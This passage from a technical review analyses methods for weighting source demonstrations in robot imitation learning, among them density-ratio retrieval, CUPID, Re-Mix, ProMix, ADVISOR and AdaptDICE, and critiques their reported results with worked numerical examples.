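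In *Data Retrieval with Importance Weights for Few-Shot Imitation Learning*, Xie, Chand and colleagues (2025) replace the nearest-neighbor distance with a density ratio. They estimate the target density, p_T, by averaging small Gaussian bumps placed on every target pair. They estimate the source density, p_S, in the same way, and keep the source pairs with the highest p_T / p_S.

Averaging the bumps makes the estimate less sensitive to a single odd target example. Suppose one source pair lies at distance 1 from an isolated target pair, and another lies at distance 1.5 from each of ten target pairs. Nearest-neighbor retrieval ranks the first higher. With bumps of width 1, the first has a density of e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 and the second 10 × e^(−1.125) ≈ 3.2, up to the same constant factor, so the second ranks higher. Xie and colleagues show that nearest-neighbor retrieval is the limiting case as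 the bump width shrinks to zero.

Dividing by the source density corrects for behavior that is overrepresented in the source. Suppose the robot spends half its steps reaching and half placing in the target demonstrations, but 80 percent reaching and 20 percent placing in the source. If retrieval uses only the target density, both phases score equally, and the retrieved data keep the source's 80 to 20 split. The density ratio is 0.5/0.8 ≈ 0.63 for reaching and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for placing. Sampling source steps in proportion to this ratio restores the even split.

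Xie and colleagues instead keep everything above a threshold, which is simpler and less noisy than sampling in proportion but, as they acknowledge, leaves some bias. In this example, a threshold of 1 would keep only the placing steps.

#### How much the density ratio helps

The simulated tests included five household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, each with five target demonstrations, and a source dataset that covers many other tasks. The average success rate was 47.4 percent with target data alone, 64.2 percent with nearest-neighbor retrieval, and 70.0 percent with the density ratio on the same features. Adding the ratio to two other retrieval methods, which use different features, raised the average by 5.8 and 4.4 percentage points.

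Most of the gain on LIBERO came from the smoothing. A version that used the smoothed target density without dividing by the source density averaged 69.6 percent success, 0.4 points below the full method. The division mattered much more on Square, where the robot puts a square nut on a peg. There it raised success from 61 to 84 percent.

The researchers also tested three tasks on a real WidowX arm, with 20 rollouts per task. In total, the robot completed 8 of 60 rollouts with target data alone, 13 with nearest-neighbor retrieval and 34 with the density ratio. The source demonstrations came from the same type of arm, so these results concern transfer between tasks and scenes and do not show that the ratio works across different types of robot.

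The amount of data retrieved also matters. Half of the 400 source demonstrations for Square put the nut on the wrong peg. Success was 71 percent when the method retrieved 20 percent of the source data and 88 percent when it retrieved half. When it retrieved 60 percent, success fell to 54 percent because the method had to include demonstrations of the wrong task. The ranking was the same throughout, so retrieving too much data can cause harm even when the ranking is good.

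### When source and target are too easy to tell apart

A classifier that distinguishes the two domains can also estimate the density ratio, as in Wang and colleagues' method. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of source and target examples and assigns a source example a probability c of coming from the target, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). An example with c = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25.

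If the classifier separates the domains perfectly, c is close to zero for every source example, and the weights no longer rank the examples usefully. Rescaling the weights to sum to one then turns tiny differences in c into large differences in weight. An example with c = 0.000001 gets 100 times the weight of one with c = 0.00000001, although both are almost certainly source examples and the difference may be due to chance in training. The transferability score has the same weakness if the learner's policy reproduces none of the demonstrated steps, since D is then close to zero for all of them.

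This situation is likely with camera images. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, a small network could identify the domain from a policy's features almost perfectly. This network is correct, since an image with a simulator's lighting may never occur on the real robot, which would make its true density ratio zero. But the lighting may be irrelevant to how the robot should move.

Smoother estimates do not solve this problem by themselves. Suppose two independent numbers describe each example. The first describes its appearance, and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around 0 in the target and around 10 in the source. The second describes the task, and is centered on 0 in both domains, with a standard deviation of 1 in the target and 3 in the source. For an example with appearance z and task value u, the logarithm of the density ratio is

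50 − 10z + ln 3 − (4/9)u².

Moving from the center of the target task to three standard deviations away lowers this by 4. A change of 0.4 in appearance has the same effect. The ratio therefore ranks source examples mainly by how little they look like source examples, and how relevant their task is hardly affects the ranking.

A better remedy is to ignore features that distinguish the domains but do not affect the action. Qiu and colleagues compare states such as positions and velocities, which all their robots share, so lighting and camera angle do not affect the comparison. Cao's feasibility scores use a distance, so even when the robot can reproduce no demonstration exactly, they still distinguish those it can nearly reproduce from those it cannot come close to reproducing.

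The features used for weighting can also differ from the policy's features. Lei and colleagues found that a policy can do worse without information about its domain, but a team could remove that information from the weighting features and keep it in the policy. The weighting features must vary smoothly. When Xie and colleagues used features from a training method that does not encourage smoothness, using the density ratio lowered average success on LIBERO from 58.4 to 55.7 percent.

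### Why similar demonstrations may not be useful

Even with suitable features, similarity is only a proxy for usefulness. Flow Retrieval, one of the methods that Xie and colleagues tested, selects source data whose visual motion between frames resembles that of the target data. Its average success rate on LIBERO was 47.4 percent, the same as with target data alone. On one task, which involves a can of soup and a box of cheese, the retrieved data caused negative transfer despite this resemblance. The success rate was 37 percent, against 58 percent for target data alone.

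Much of the problem comes from tasks that look alike for most of their length. The wrong-peg demonstrations in Square begin with the same reach and grasp as the right ones. Many LIBERO tasks start from similar arrangements, so on one task about 40 percent of the data nearest-neighbor retrieval selected came from the opening phase, which the target demonstrations already covered. Similar features can also hide differences between robots. For example, the same command moves a UR5 and a Franka arm different distances.

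Dissimilar source data can still be very useful. If the target demonstrations never show the gripper missing a handle, the target density is close to zero in states where it does. Weighting by the density ratio then discards source steps that show how to recover, even though the cloned policy may need them as soon as it makes a mistake. If source data help mainly by covering such states, as Wei and colleagues suggested, a strict similarity filter removes much of the benefit along with the harm.

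Similarity is still informative on average. Retrieval with the density ratio beat target-only training on all nine tasks, and ordinary nearest-neighbor retrieval did so on most of them. Comparing short segments instead of whole demonstrations also helps, because a robot can learn to pick up a box of pudding from a demonstration in which the box ends up in the wrong place. But no similarity measure can make up for a skill missing from the source data. On a task of putting a mug in a microwave, the density ratio did no better than nearest-neighbor retrieval, because the source data contained no example of inserting anything into a microwave.

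### Which demonstrations change the outcome

Methods can also estimate a demonstration's usefulness directly from the robot's successes and failures. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) defines a demonstration's influence as the rate at which the policy's expected return changes as that demonstration's weight in the training loss increases. More weight should help if the influence is positive and hurt if it is negative.

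Measuring this by retraining the policy once for every demonstration would be far too slow. CUPID estimates it from the gradients of a single trained policy:

1. Run the policy several times and score each rollout R = +1 for success or −1 for failure.
2. For every action in a rollout and every step in a demonstration, estimate how much extra weight on that step would change the log-probability of that action.
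3. Add up these effects for each rollout to get a total, A, and average R × A over all the rollouts.

Suppose four of ten rollouts succeed and six fail, and a demonstration has a total effect of 2 on each success and 3 on each failure. Its score is (4 × 2 − 6 × 3)/10 = −1. Another demonstration, with an effect of 3 on each success and 1 on each failure, scores (4 × 3 − 6 × 1)/10 = 0.6. The first demonstration mostly encourages actions that lead this policy to fail, even if it shows the task performed flawlessly.

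Agia and colleagues designed CUPID to select among demonstrations of mixed quality. On RoboMimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, they used it to train state-of-the-art diffusion policies with less than a third of the demonstrations. They also found that general measures of demonstration quality sometimes did worse than random selection. The RoboMimic result does not test transfer between robots, but CUPID's calculation does not require demonstrations from the target robot, as long as one policy can train on them and the rollouts take place on the target.

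The estimate is least reliable when the policy is very poor. If the policy fails in every possible rollout, a small change in the weights leaves the expected return the same, so every demonstration has a true influence of zero. The estimated scores will still differ, but only from noise. Even when the policy sometimes succeeds, a handful of rollouts may give an unstable ranking, and greater certainty requires more rollouts.

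The influence also estimates the effect of a small change to the current training mix, so it may not predict what happens when two thirds of the demonstrations are removed. Two demonstrations may each look dispensable only because the other is present. Retraining on the selected data and testing the new policy on fresh rollouts would show whether the prediction holds.

### Which datasets the policy has yet to learn

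Estimating the influence of every demonstration takes a lot of computation when a collection has hundreds of thousands of them. *Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each dataset one weight, based on how well a policy has learned it.

Re-Mix weights datasets by excess loss, which is a policy's loss on a dataset minus the loss of a reference policy trained beforehand on the ordinary mix. It doesn't use the policy's loss alone because some datasets contain random or inconsistent actions that no policy can predict. If both policies do badly on a dataset, the excess is small and the dataset gets little extra weight. If the reference does much better, the policy has room to improve. Training alternates between lowering the weighted excess loss and raising the weights of the datasets where the excess loss is largest. The resulting weights set the mix for training a new, final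 policy.

Sima, Xue and Guo (2026), in *ProMix*, find the weights with a much smaller policy, called a proxy. If gᵢ is the proxy's excess loss on dataset i and pᵢ is the dataset's current weight, the update is

new pᵢ ∝ pᵢ × exp(η[gᵢ − λ(1 + log pᵢ)]),

after which the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The step size η is 0.01. The term with λ, which is 0.1, holds back weights that are already large, so that one dataset does not take over. If the excess losses stayed fixed, the weights would settle in proportion to exp(gᵢ/λ).

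Sima and colleagues give an example with two datasets. The first is so noisy that the reference and proxy policies both have a loss of 0.90. On the second, the reference has a loss of 0.50 and the proxy 0.60. The proxy's excess losses over the reference are therefore 0 and 0.10, and the weights settle at 27 and 73 percent. Using the proxy's plain losses of 0.90 and 0.60 in the same formula would give the noisy dataset about 95 percent of the weight.

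How actions are scaled can also distort the weights. Hejna and colleagues mixed real demonstrations with others whose actions they had replaced with random noise. When they only rescaled the real actions to lie between −1 and 1, the noise actions were larger and produced larger losses, so the noisy demonstrations received 94 percent of the weight. Giving both datasets the same mean and spread reduced the noisy demonstrations' share to 16 percent. If the reference policy has memorized its training data, its loss is close to zero everywhere, so the excess loss is almost the same as the plain loss. Re-Mix stops training early to avoid this.

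In real-robot tests, Re-Mix outperformed uniform weights by 38 percent on average and human experts' weights by 32 percent. In tests by Sima and colleagues on seven robot datasets, average success was 68.4 percent with uniform weights, 74.8 percent with Re-Mix and 76.2 percent with ProMix. The difference between Re-Mix and ProMix is within the margin of error, but ProMix took 11 GPU-hours to find its weights, compared with an estimated 192 for Re-Mix with a seven-billion-parameter model.

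ProMix helped more on the worst-performing dataset, where it raised success from 51.4 percent with uniform weights to 68.5 percent. Removing the reference policy reduced success to 54.2 percent. Removing the λ term reduced it to 48.7 percent, lower than with uniform weights, because almost all the weight went to a single dataset.

These methods are designed to raise the worst score. Hejna and colleagues want a policy that does well across all the datasets, with no particular target task assumed. A team with one target robot has a different goal. Suppose it adds its own 20 demonstrations to the collection, and the proxy soon matches the reference on them while another robot's dataset still has an excess loss of 0.3. That dataset would settle at e³ ≈ 20 times the weight of the team's own, whether or not it helps the target robot.

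These results also do not show that the weights prevent negative transfer, because Sima and colleagues compared ways to mix the seven datasets but did not include a policy trained on each dataset alone. The worst-performing robot did much better than under uniform mixing, but it might have done better still with only its own data.

### Whether the learner can copy the teacher

Sometimes a demonstration misleads because the teacher knew something the learner cannot observe. For example, a planning program in a simulator may use the exact position of a hidden object, while the real robot has only a camera. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proposed ADVISOR, a method for this case that gives each state its own weight.

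Copying a teacher can hurt a learner who lacks the teacher's information. In one example, the learner faces a row of doors. The first needs a code and gives a reward of 1. One of the others gives 2 and the rest give −2, and the door worth 2 changes between episodes. The teacher knows which door that is and always opens it. The learner doesn't know, so copying the teacher means picking one of the unlocked doors at random. With four doors, three of them unlocked, the average reward is (2 − 2 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.67. The learner would do better to ignore the teacher's choice and enter the code.

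ADVISOR trains an auxiliary policy purely to imitate the teacher from the learner's own observations. The weight of the imitation loss in state s is

w(s) = exp(−α × d(s)),

where d(s) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the auxiliary policy's action probabilities are from the teacher's. The remaining weight, 1 − w(s), goes to reinforcement learning. If the teacher always takes one particular action in a state, w(s) is simply the probability that the auxiliary policy gives to that action, raised to the power α. With α = 4, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 0.96, while the one-in-three guess at the doors gives 0.01.

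On the door task, pure imitation scored −0.59, reinforcement learning scored 0, and the best fixed or sequential combination of the two scored −0.17. ADVISOR scored 1, the most that a learner can expect without knowing the good door. In a more realistic test, where a simulated robot had to navigate to a given point, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2 percent of the time, compared with 79.0 percent for reinforcement learning and 76.7 percent for imitation. When the robot had to find an object, ADVISOR learned faster, but its final success rate was slightly lower than that of reinforcement learning alone (29.9 versus 31.6 percent).

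ADVISOR needs a reward because the learner must have something else to learn from when it stops imitating. Most behavior-cloning datasets don't include rewards. Target demonstrations could replace the reward, but only in the states they cover.

The signal also fails when the teacher is predictable but its actions don't suit the learner's body. Weihs and colleagues found that ADVISOR could handle a teacher that gave random instructions near the goal, because the auxiliary policy could not predict them. But a policy can learn to predict commands recorded on a UR5 arm accurately from the camera image, so the weight would stay close to 1 even though the same commands make a Franka arm stop short. AdaptDICE, a method for simulated control, also sets its source weight from errors, so its success depends on whether those errors reflect how well the source knowledge works in the target domain.

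## Adaptive weighting in simulated locomotion and arm control

AdaptDICE, which Chu and colleagues released in February 2026, trains a policy for a target robot that may have only one run labeled as expert. The target robot also has unlabeled runs of mixed quality, most of them random, and a second robot, the source, has hundreds of expert runs. AdaptDICE clones only the target robot's actions, and the source data influence how much weight each action gets in the loss.

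The policy therefore never copies a command meant for another robot, but it can't learn an action that is missing from the target runs. If none of those runs shows how to recover from a stumble, the policy can't learn to recover, whatever the weights. Bad weights can still ruin the policy by making it copy the random runs.

### How source data set the weights

Without its source term, AdaptDICE is the same as an earlier method for learning from a few expert runs and many imperfect ones. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *DemoDICE*, look for the policy π that minimizes

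KL(d_π ‖ d_E) + α × KL(d_π ‖ d_U).

Here d_π is the policy's occupancy, the share of time it spends on each state-action pair, with later steps discounted. d_E is the expert's occupancy, d_U is the occupancy of all the target data, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term keeps the policy close to situations the data cover, and Chu and colleagues give it a small weight, α = 0.05. Kim and colleagues turned this into a convex problem, which is more stable to solve than GAIL-style adversarial training.

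In practice, DemoDICE works in three steps:

1. Train a discriminator c(s, a) to tell the labeled expert steps from the target data as a whole. The quantity r = ln[c/(1 − c)] then estimates ln(d_E/d_U). It serves as a reward, and is positive for steps that are more common in the expert's runs.
2. Learn a value ν(s) for each state, and from it the advantage of each step, A(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state) − ν(s), with a discount factor γ of 0.99.
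3. Clone the target data, weighting each step by w = exp(A/(1 + α)).

The value function lets a step receive weight even if the expert rarely takes it. Suppose a step has a reward of −1 but moves the robot from a state with value 3 to one with value 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, its advantage is −1 + 0.99 × 5 − 3 = 0.95, so its weight is about 2.5. A step that returns the robot to a normal stride can therefore receive more weight than most of the data.

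AdaptDICE first runs DemoDICE on the source data to get a source value function and source weights. It then learns two maps to look up these weights for a target step. G converts a target state into a source state, and H converts a target state and action into a source action. When the target is a five-legged Ant and the source has four legs, G converts a state of 31 numbers into one of 27. Another network, trained beforehand on source data, limits the converted states and actions to ones that are possible for the source robot.

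The maps need no paired demonstrations. Training adjusts them to reduce the average of

| r(s, a) + γ × Q_src(next step, mapped) − Q_src(this step, mapped) |,

where r is the target reward from the discriminator and Q_src is the source value of taking an action in a state. This is a Bellman error. It is zero when the value of each step equals its reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

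The Bellman error can be low even when the maps don't match corresponding motions. If the reward were the same number r on every target step, the maps could send every step to a single source pair with value r/(1 − 0.99) = 100r. The error would be zero, but every target step would get the same source weight.

The final weight of each target step is a mixture,

w(s, a) = β × w_src(G(s), H(s, a)) + (1 − β) × w_tar(s, a).

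Setting β to 0 gives DemoDICE, the target-only baseline, and setting it to 1 gives the source-only baseline. The source-only baseline still uses target information, because its policy clones target actions and its maps use the target reward.

β is the source's true share of the weight only if the two sets of weights have the same average. If the source weights average 4 and the target weights average 1, a β of 0.2 gives the source half of the total, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. DemoDICE's loss does not fix this scale. Adding a constant C to every state's value leaves the loss unchanged but multiplies all the weights by exp(−(1 − γ)C/(1 + α)). This is harmless when there is only one set of weights, but the formulas of Chu and colleagues include no step that puts both sets on the same scale before mixing them.

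### What the theorem guarantees

Let a be the average error of the source weights over the target data, and b the average error of the target weights. Both errors are measured against the ideal weights, the exact solution of DemoDICE's problem in the target domain. By the triangle inequality, the average error of the mixture is at most

βa + (1 − β)b.

If β is 0 when b is no larger than a, and 1 otherwise, this bound equals the smaller of a and b. AdaptDICE's main guarantee is that the mixed weights are then no worse than those from the better domain. Choosing β this way requires knowing which error is smaller, but the errors depend on the ideal weights, which nobody knows. The guarantee therefore does not contradict the earlier result that no rule based on data alone is always safe.

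The theorem also bounds the target error b by a quantity that shrinks roughly as 1/√t after t training iterations. The proof assumes a finite number of states and exact gradients, so it leaves out the error from having only one labeled expert run. With enough iterations, b approaches zero and the rule would select the target weights alone, unless the source weights were perfect. The most source data can do in the theorem is therefore to speed up training. In practice, people use source data because target data are scarce. The theorem bounds errors in the weights but does not bound the return.

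Chu and colleagues do not use the all-or-nothing rule in training, because β could jump back and forth when the two errors are similar. They use

β = (1/a) / (1/a + 1/b) = b/(a + b).

Substituting this into the bound gives 2ab/(a + b). If the source error is 0.4 and the target error is 0.1, β is 0.2 and the bound is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16, compared with 0.1 for the target weights alone. As the source error grows, the bound approaches twice the target error, so the smooth rule guarantees only that the error is less than double that of the better domain.

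The actual error depends on whether the two sets of weights err in the same direction. If both are too high on every step, the mixture's error is the full 0.16. If the source weights are always too high by 0.4 and the target weights always too low by 0.1, the errors cancel exactly.

In an intermediate case, the errors are independent and average to zero, with standard deviations of 0.4 for the source and 0.1 for the target. The mixture then has an expected squared error of 0.2² × 0.4² + 0.8² × 0.1² = 0.0128, compared with 0.0100 for the target weights alone. The best β would be about 0.06, because it should depend on the squares of the errors. In this case, the smooth rule does worse than the target weights alone whenever the source error is more than about 2.4 times the target error.

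### Estimating the errors

AdaptDICE can't measure a or b, so it uses the current target weights in place of the ideal ones. It estimates the source error as the average difference between the source weights and the current target weights. It estimates the target error as the average difference between the current target weights and those from the previous iteration, smoothed with a moving average.

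The second estimate measures how fast the target weights are changing, not how wrong they are. Suppose the ideal weight and the source weight of a step are both 2, but the target weight has settled near 1 and changes by only 0.01 per iteration. The estimated errors are 1 for the source and 0.01 for the target, so β is about 0.01. The true errors are 0 and 1, so β should be 1. Lowering the learning rate would also tend to lower β, because the target weights would change less at each iteration without being more accurate.

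The rule therefore tends to rely on the source while the target weights are still changing and on the target once they settle. This may be a sensible training schedule, and Chu and colleagues describe a gradual transition from source to target. But this schedule does not show that the method has detected which domain is more reliable.

AdaptDICE also uses the same data to learn the target weights and to judge them. To test whether this matters, the researchers split the target data in half, learned the weights on one half and computed β on the other, then swapped the halves and combined the two losses. On Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah, this sometimes helped early in training but made little difference to the final return, so reusing the data seems to do little harm. However, they still used the held-out half to measure the change between iterations, so the test does not address whether that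 change is a good proxy for error.

### Results on six tasks

Chu and colleagues tested AdaptDICE on three simulated walkers and three robot-arm tasks. The target Hopper has an extra thigh, the target HalfCheetah has an extra back leg, and the target Ant has a fifth leg. In the arm tasks, the source is a Panda arm and the target is a UR5e. The source dataset has 400 labeled expert runs and 2,000 unlabeled runs, of which 400 are also expert and the rest are random.

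In the main experiments, the target dataset has one labeled expert run. On four tasks, it also has one unlabeled expert run and 100 random ones. On Hopper and table wiping, it has ten unlabeled expert runs and 50 random ones, so 11 of the 61 runs are expert but only one is labeled.

The most informative experiment compares AdaptDICE with its source-only and target-only versions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the return over five random seeds.

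| Task | Source-only | Target-only | AdaptDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,039 ± 367 | 2,534 ± 200 | 2,290 ± 329 |
| Ant | 1,048 ± 129 | 3,922 ± 247 | 3,673 ± 451 |
| HalfCheetah | −2.0 ± 0.6 | −2.3 ± 1.6 | 4,171 ± 2,659 |
| Block lifting | 4.3 ± 3.7 | 11.9 ± 13.3 | 38.5 ± 13.9 |
| Door opening | 60.1 ± 16.5 | 58.1 ± 7.3 | 139.5 ± 30.8 |
| Table wiping | 2.9 ± 4.1 | 13.9 ± 13.0 | 19.7 ± 18.5 |

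AdaptDICE scored about 10 percent lower than target-only training on Hopper and about 6 percent lower on Ant. With five seeds, a 95 percent interval for the difference in return runs from a loss of about 660 to a gain of about 170 on Hopper, and from a loss of about 810 to a gain of about 310 on Ant. These results do not establish negative transfer, but they also do not rule out a loss of a fifth of the return.

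Ant is the best example of AdaptDICE limiting harm. Using the source weights alone gave a return of 1,048, and AdaptDICE closed most of the gap between that and the target-only return. On the other four tasks, AdaptDICE had the highest mean. Its gains over target-only training are clear on HalfCheetah, block lifting and door opening, but the difference on table wiping is well within the variation between seeds.

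#### Why the mixture works on HalfCheetah

On HalfCheetah, both single-domain versions failed completely, while the mixture reached a return of 4,171. Reducing the weight of a bad source could at best restore the target-only return of about −2, so down-weighting alone cannot explain the mixture's result.

The two sets of weights may emphasize different parts of the expert's stride. Suppose the target weights give 4 to the expert's push-off steps, the source weights give 4 to the expert's landing steps, and both give 0.5 to everything else. Neither set is enough to learn the whole stride, because each gives half of it the same weight as random motion. An equal mixture gives 2.25 to both halves and 0.5 to the random steps.

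Mixing might also help only by evening out extreme weights, in which case the source knowledge itself might not matter. But in a separate experiment, AdaptDICE's return on HalfCheetah was −5.7 with one source expert run and 8,233 with 100, which suggests that the quality of the source weights does matter. Shuffling the source weights among the target steps would test this more directly. If the gain remained, it could not come from source knowledge.

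In the training curves, the Bellman error of the maps hardly fell on Ant or HalfCheetah, and the researchers conclude that the source provided little useful information on these tasks. That is consistent with the failure of the source-only version, but it makes the large gain from adding the source weights on HalfCheetah harder to explain.

It is also unclear why target-only training failed on HalfCheetah and succeeded on Ant, since both had two expert runs and 100 random ones. The runs may have differed in length. In the standard versions of these tasks, a HalfCheetah run always continues to its full length, however badly the robot moves, whereas an Ant run can end early. If random Ant runs were a tenth as long as expert ones, 100 of them would contain as many steps as 10 expert runs. Expert runs would then supply 2/(2 + 10), or 17 percent, of the steps on Ant, compared with 2 percent on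 HalfCheetah.

*Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* argues that keeping a policy close to the whole dataset can be too restrictive when most of the data are very poor. DemoDICE has such a constraint, which could explain its failure on HalfCheetah, but Chu and colleagues did not test this.

#### More target data

AdaptDICE did better with larger target datasets. On HalfCheetah, its return rose to 9,296 with five labeled expert runs instead of one, and to 10,106 with one labeled run and five times as many unlabeled ones. Chu and colleagues attribute the second gain to the abundance of imperfect data, but the larger unlabeled set also contained more expert runs. On Ant, HalfCheetah, block lifting and door opening, both larger datasets had six expert runs in total, compared with two in the original. The one with a single labeled run had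 the higher mean on all four tasks, so the number of expert runs in the data may matter more than the number of labels.

The paper does not report target-only results for these larger datasets, so it is unclear whether the source data still helped.

### Fixed weights and smaller source datasets

Chu and colleagues make two further claims for adaptive weighting that their experiments do not fully support. The first is that an adaptive β matches or beats the best fixed β. They compared it with fixed values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on Hopper and Ant, and found that smaller fixed values generally did better when the domains were far apart. Despite this trend, they left β = 0 out of the comparison. The table above includes it as the target-only version, which has a higher mean return than AdaptDICE on both tasks.

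The comparison also leaves out the tasks on which mixing helped. A fixed β of 0.3 might do as well as the adaptive rule on HalfCheetah or door opening, in which case the benefit would come from mixing the two sets of weights, not from adapting β. The results therefore support using source-derived weights on these tasks but give little evidence that adjusting them during training helps.

The reported returns contradict the second claim, which is that performance is "relatively insensitive to the amount of source data" in most environments because AdaptDICE reduces the weight of unreliable source information.

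| Task | 1 source expert run | 100 runs | 400 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,384 | 3,025 | 3,569 |
| Ant | 1,786 | 3,262 | 5,024 |
| HalfCheetah | −5.7 | 8,233 | 11,159 |
| Block lifting | 28.4 | 165.7 | 193.5 |
| Door opening | 13.9 | 164.5 | 203.0 |
| Table wiping | 4.9 | 80.8 | 85.4 |

The return rises with the amount of source data on every task. Increasing the source data from one expert run to 400 multiplies the return by about 1.5 on Hopper, 2.8 on Ant and 15 on door opening. With one run, the return on Ant is 1,786, less than half of the 3,922 that target-only training achieved in the main experiment. If the adaptive rule protected the policy from poor source knowledge, the two returns should be close.

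The two experiments evidently used different settings, so this comparison is not reliable evidence of severe negative transfer. The main experiment also had 400 labeled source expert runs, yet its returns are much lower than those in the last column (for example, 3,673 against 5,024 on Ant and 38.5 against 193.5 on block lifting). The paper does not explain the difference or give standard deviations for the second experiment. If the second experiment used more target data, the matching target-only return would probably be higher than 3,922, and the loss with one source run would be even larger. Running the target-only version under the second experiment's settings would show whether negative transfer occurred and how large it was.

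### Changed physics and rival methods

Extra limbs change both the robot's body and the number of variables that describe it. To test a change in physics alone, Chu and colleagues doubled gravity for Hopper and cut ground friction to a tenth for Ant. They report that AdaptDICE consistently outperformed the baseline methods, but they show the results only as training curves, so the size of any gain over target-only training is hard to judge.

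The rival methods are also weak baselines, because most of them were used outside the conditions they were designed for. One of them, SMODICE (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2022, *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*), matches the states that an expert visits and ignores the expert's actions, so the expert can have a different body. In a simple example, the expert moves diagonally on a grid while the learner can move only horizontally or vertically, and SMODICE still finds the best policy from random data. A second term in SMODICE's objective keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior (*CEIL*, 2023).

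SMODICE assumes that both robots describe their states with the same variables. Chu and colleagues made the state vectors the same length by adding zeros or cutting off entries, but either method makes comparing the states much less meaningful. The original HalfCheetah has 17 state variables, eight positions followed by nine velocities, and the version with the extra leg has 23, of which the first 11 are positions. If six zeros are added to the source states, the discriminator can identify the source from the zeros alone. If six entries are cut from the target states instead, the ninth entry is a velocity for the original robot and a position for the one with the extra leg.

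AdaptDICE also used a label identifying the expert target run. Chu and colleagues gave SMODICE the source expert's states and the unlabeled target data, but not this label. The label appears to matter a great deal, since SMODICE scored 86 on Ant, while target-only DemoDICE, which uses the label but no source data, scored 3,922. AdaptDICE's large lead over SMODICE on Ant therefore does not show that it transfers knowledge better.

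The other two competing methods had similar problems. GWIL aligns the two domains without target labels and normally learns by practicing in the target environment, but here it had only recorded data and a single expert run from the source domain. IGDF selects source data by learned similarity to the target. It also assumes matching state and action spaces, and Chu and colleagues had to combine it with a separate imitation method, IQ-Learn.

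Target-only DemoDICE had a higher mean return than all three rivals on four of the six tasks, so AdaptDICE's lead over those rivals does not show that source data helped. Some of AdaptDICE's leads are also uncertain. On HalfCheetah, it scored 4,171 ± 2,659 against 2,180 ± 2,422 for IGDF with IQ-Learn, and these scores are too close to separate with five seeds. With a much larger target dataset, in which half of the runs were expert, SMODICE reached 5,468 on Ant and IGDF with IQ-Learn reached 8,185 on HalfCheetah, but the paper gives no AdaptDICE results for that dataset.

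### Evidence from related methods

Other researchers have tested SMODICE under conditions closer to its design. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) took expert demonstrations from a HalfCheetah with a torso half the normal length and an Ant with two disabled legs, while the learner had imperfect data from the normal bodies. SMODICE and related methods either failed to converge or stayed well below expert performance. A new method that compares whole stretches of motion reached expert level on both tasks.

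The paper's explanation is that matching occupancies becomes unreliable when the two bodies visit different states, whereas comparing longer motions still gives credit for a partial match. AdaptDICE does not compare states across bodies directly, so the result does not fully apply to it. But its source weights depend on learned maps that may be wrong, and its target weights come from the same kind of occupancy matching.

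*MOBODY* (2025) studies changes in physics in offline reinforcement learning, training a model to predict how the target robot will move. A model trained on target data alone was inaccurate because there was too little data. A model trained on both domains predicted motion somewhere between the two robots, which is the same averaging problem that affects a cloned policy. *MOBODY* did better by learning what the domains share while encoding each domain's actions separately, so it represented the difference between the domains instead of searching for the right weight.

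*Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses adaptive weights when estimating values. Its method had the highest total score in tests with expert target data. However, the method also filters the source data locally and adds a behavior-cloning term, so the total does not show how much the weights contributed.

*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that supplied AdaptDICE's gravity and friction tests, compared a broader set of reinforcement learning results on walkers, mazes and a simulated hand, usually with far more source than target data. No method was best across all the changes in physics. PAR, which penalizes source steps that look unlike target ones, did best on the walkers but failed on the mazes and the hand.

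Pooling the source and target data and training on all of it as if it came from one domain worked surprisingly well on many tasks, and sometimes beat methods designed to handle the mismatch. Weighting source steps with a domain classifier often did worse than using a similar classifier to lower their rewards. The size of the mismatch did not reliably predict difficulty, since nearly every method did well on one Ant task with severely restricted ankles. Lyu and colleagues did not include an agent trained only on target data in their main comparisons, so those comparisons rank the methods but can't show when the source data did harm. The results suggest that an adaptive method should be expected to beat simple pooling as well as other specialized methods.

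#### Checking the weight against real rewards

The best evidence for AdaptDICE's formula comes from reinforcement learning in the target environment, where real rewards are available to check the source knowledge. *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula in its method, QAvatar. It comes from the same laboratory as AdaptDICE, so it is not an independent test, but QAvatar estimates the errors in a better way than AdaptDICE does.

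QAvatar measures the Bellman error of its source and target value functions. Suppose a value function rates a step at 10, the robot then receives a reward of 1, and the function rates the next step at 8. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first step should have been rated 1 + 0.99 × 8 = 8.92, so the error is 1.08. If the target value function settles on the wrong values, its error stays high, whereas AdaptDICE's estimate would fall.

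Chen and colleagues tested this with an Ant that had learned to run forward and now had to run backward. When QAvatar could learn how the two tasks correspond, it gave the source a high weight, because Ant's body is symmetric and running backward mirrors running forward. When the researchers prevented QAvatar from learning the correspondence, the source values rewarded exactly the wrong behavior, and the source weight stayed low. In a HalfCheetah test with a poor source policy, whose return was 1,000 instead of about 7,000, the source weight fell to a small value by the end of training. They also report no negative transfer from Hopper to table wiping, two tasks with nothing obvious in common.

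In the main tests, QAvatar reached a set score on five tasks in 44 to 73 percent as many steps as a standard target-only learner. Faster learning is the benefit that the theory behind both methods describes, but the theory offers little numerical assurance. With a discount factor of 0.99, QAvatar's bound multiplies the average Bellman error by at least two million, while the largest possible return is 100.

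Obtaining real rewards requires running the policy in the target environment, which imitation learning usually tries to avoid. A team with only recorded demonstrations could instead hold out some target expert runs and check how well the policy predicts their actions at different values of β. AdaptDICE has only one labeled run, so this check would require withholding part of its only reliable target data from training.

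## Adaptive weighting in camera-based robot manipulation

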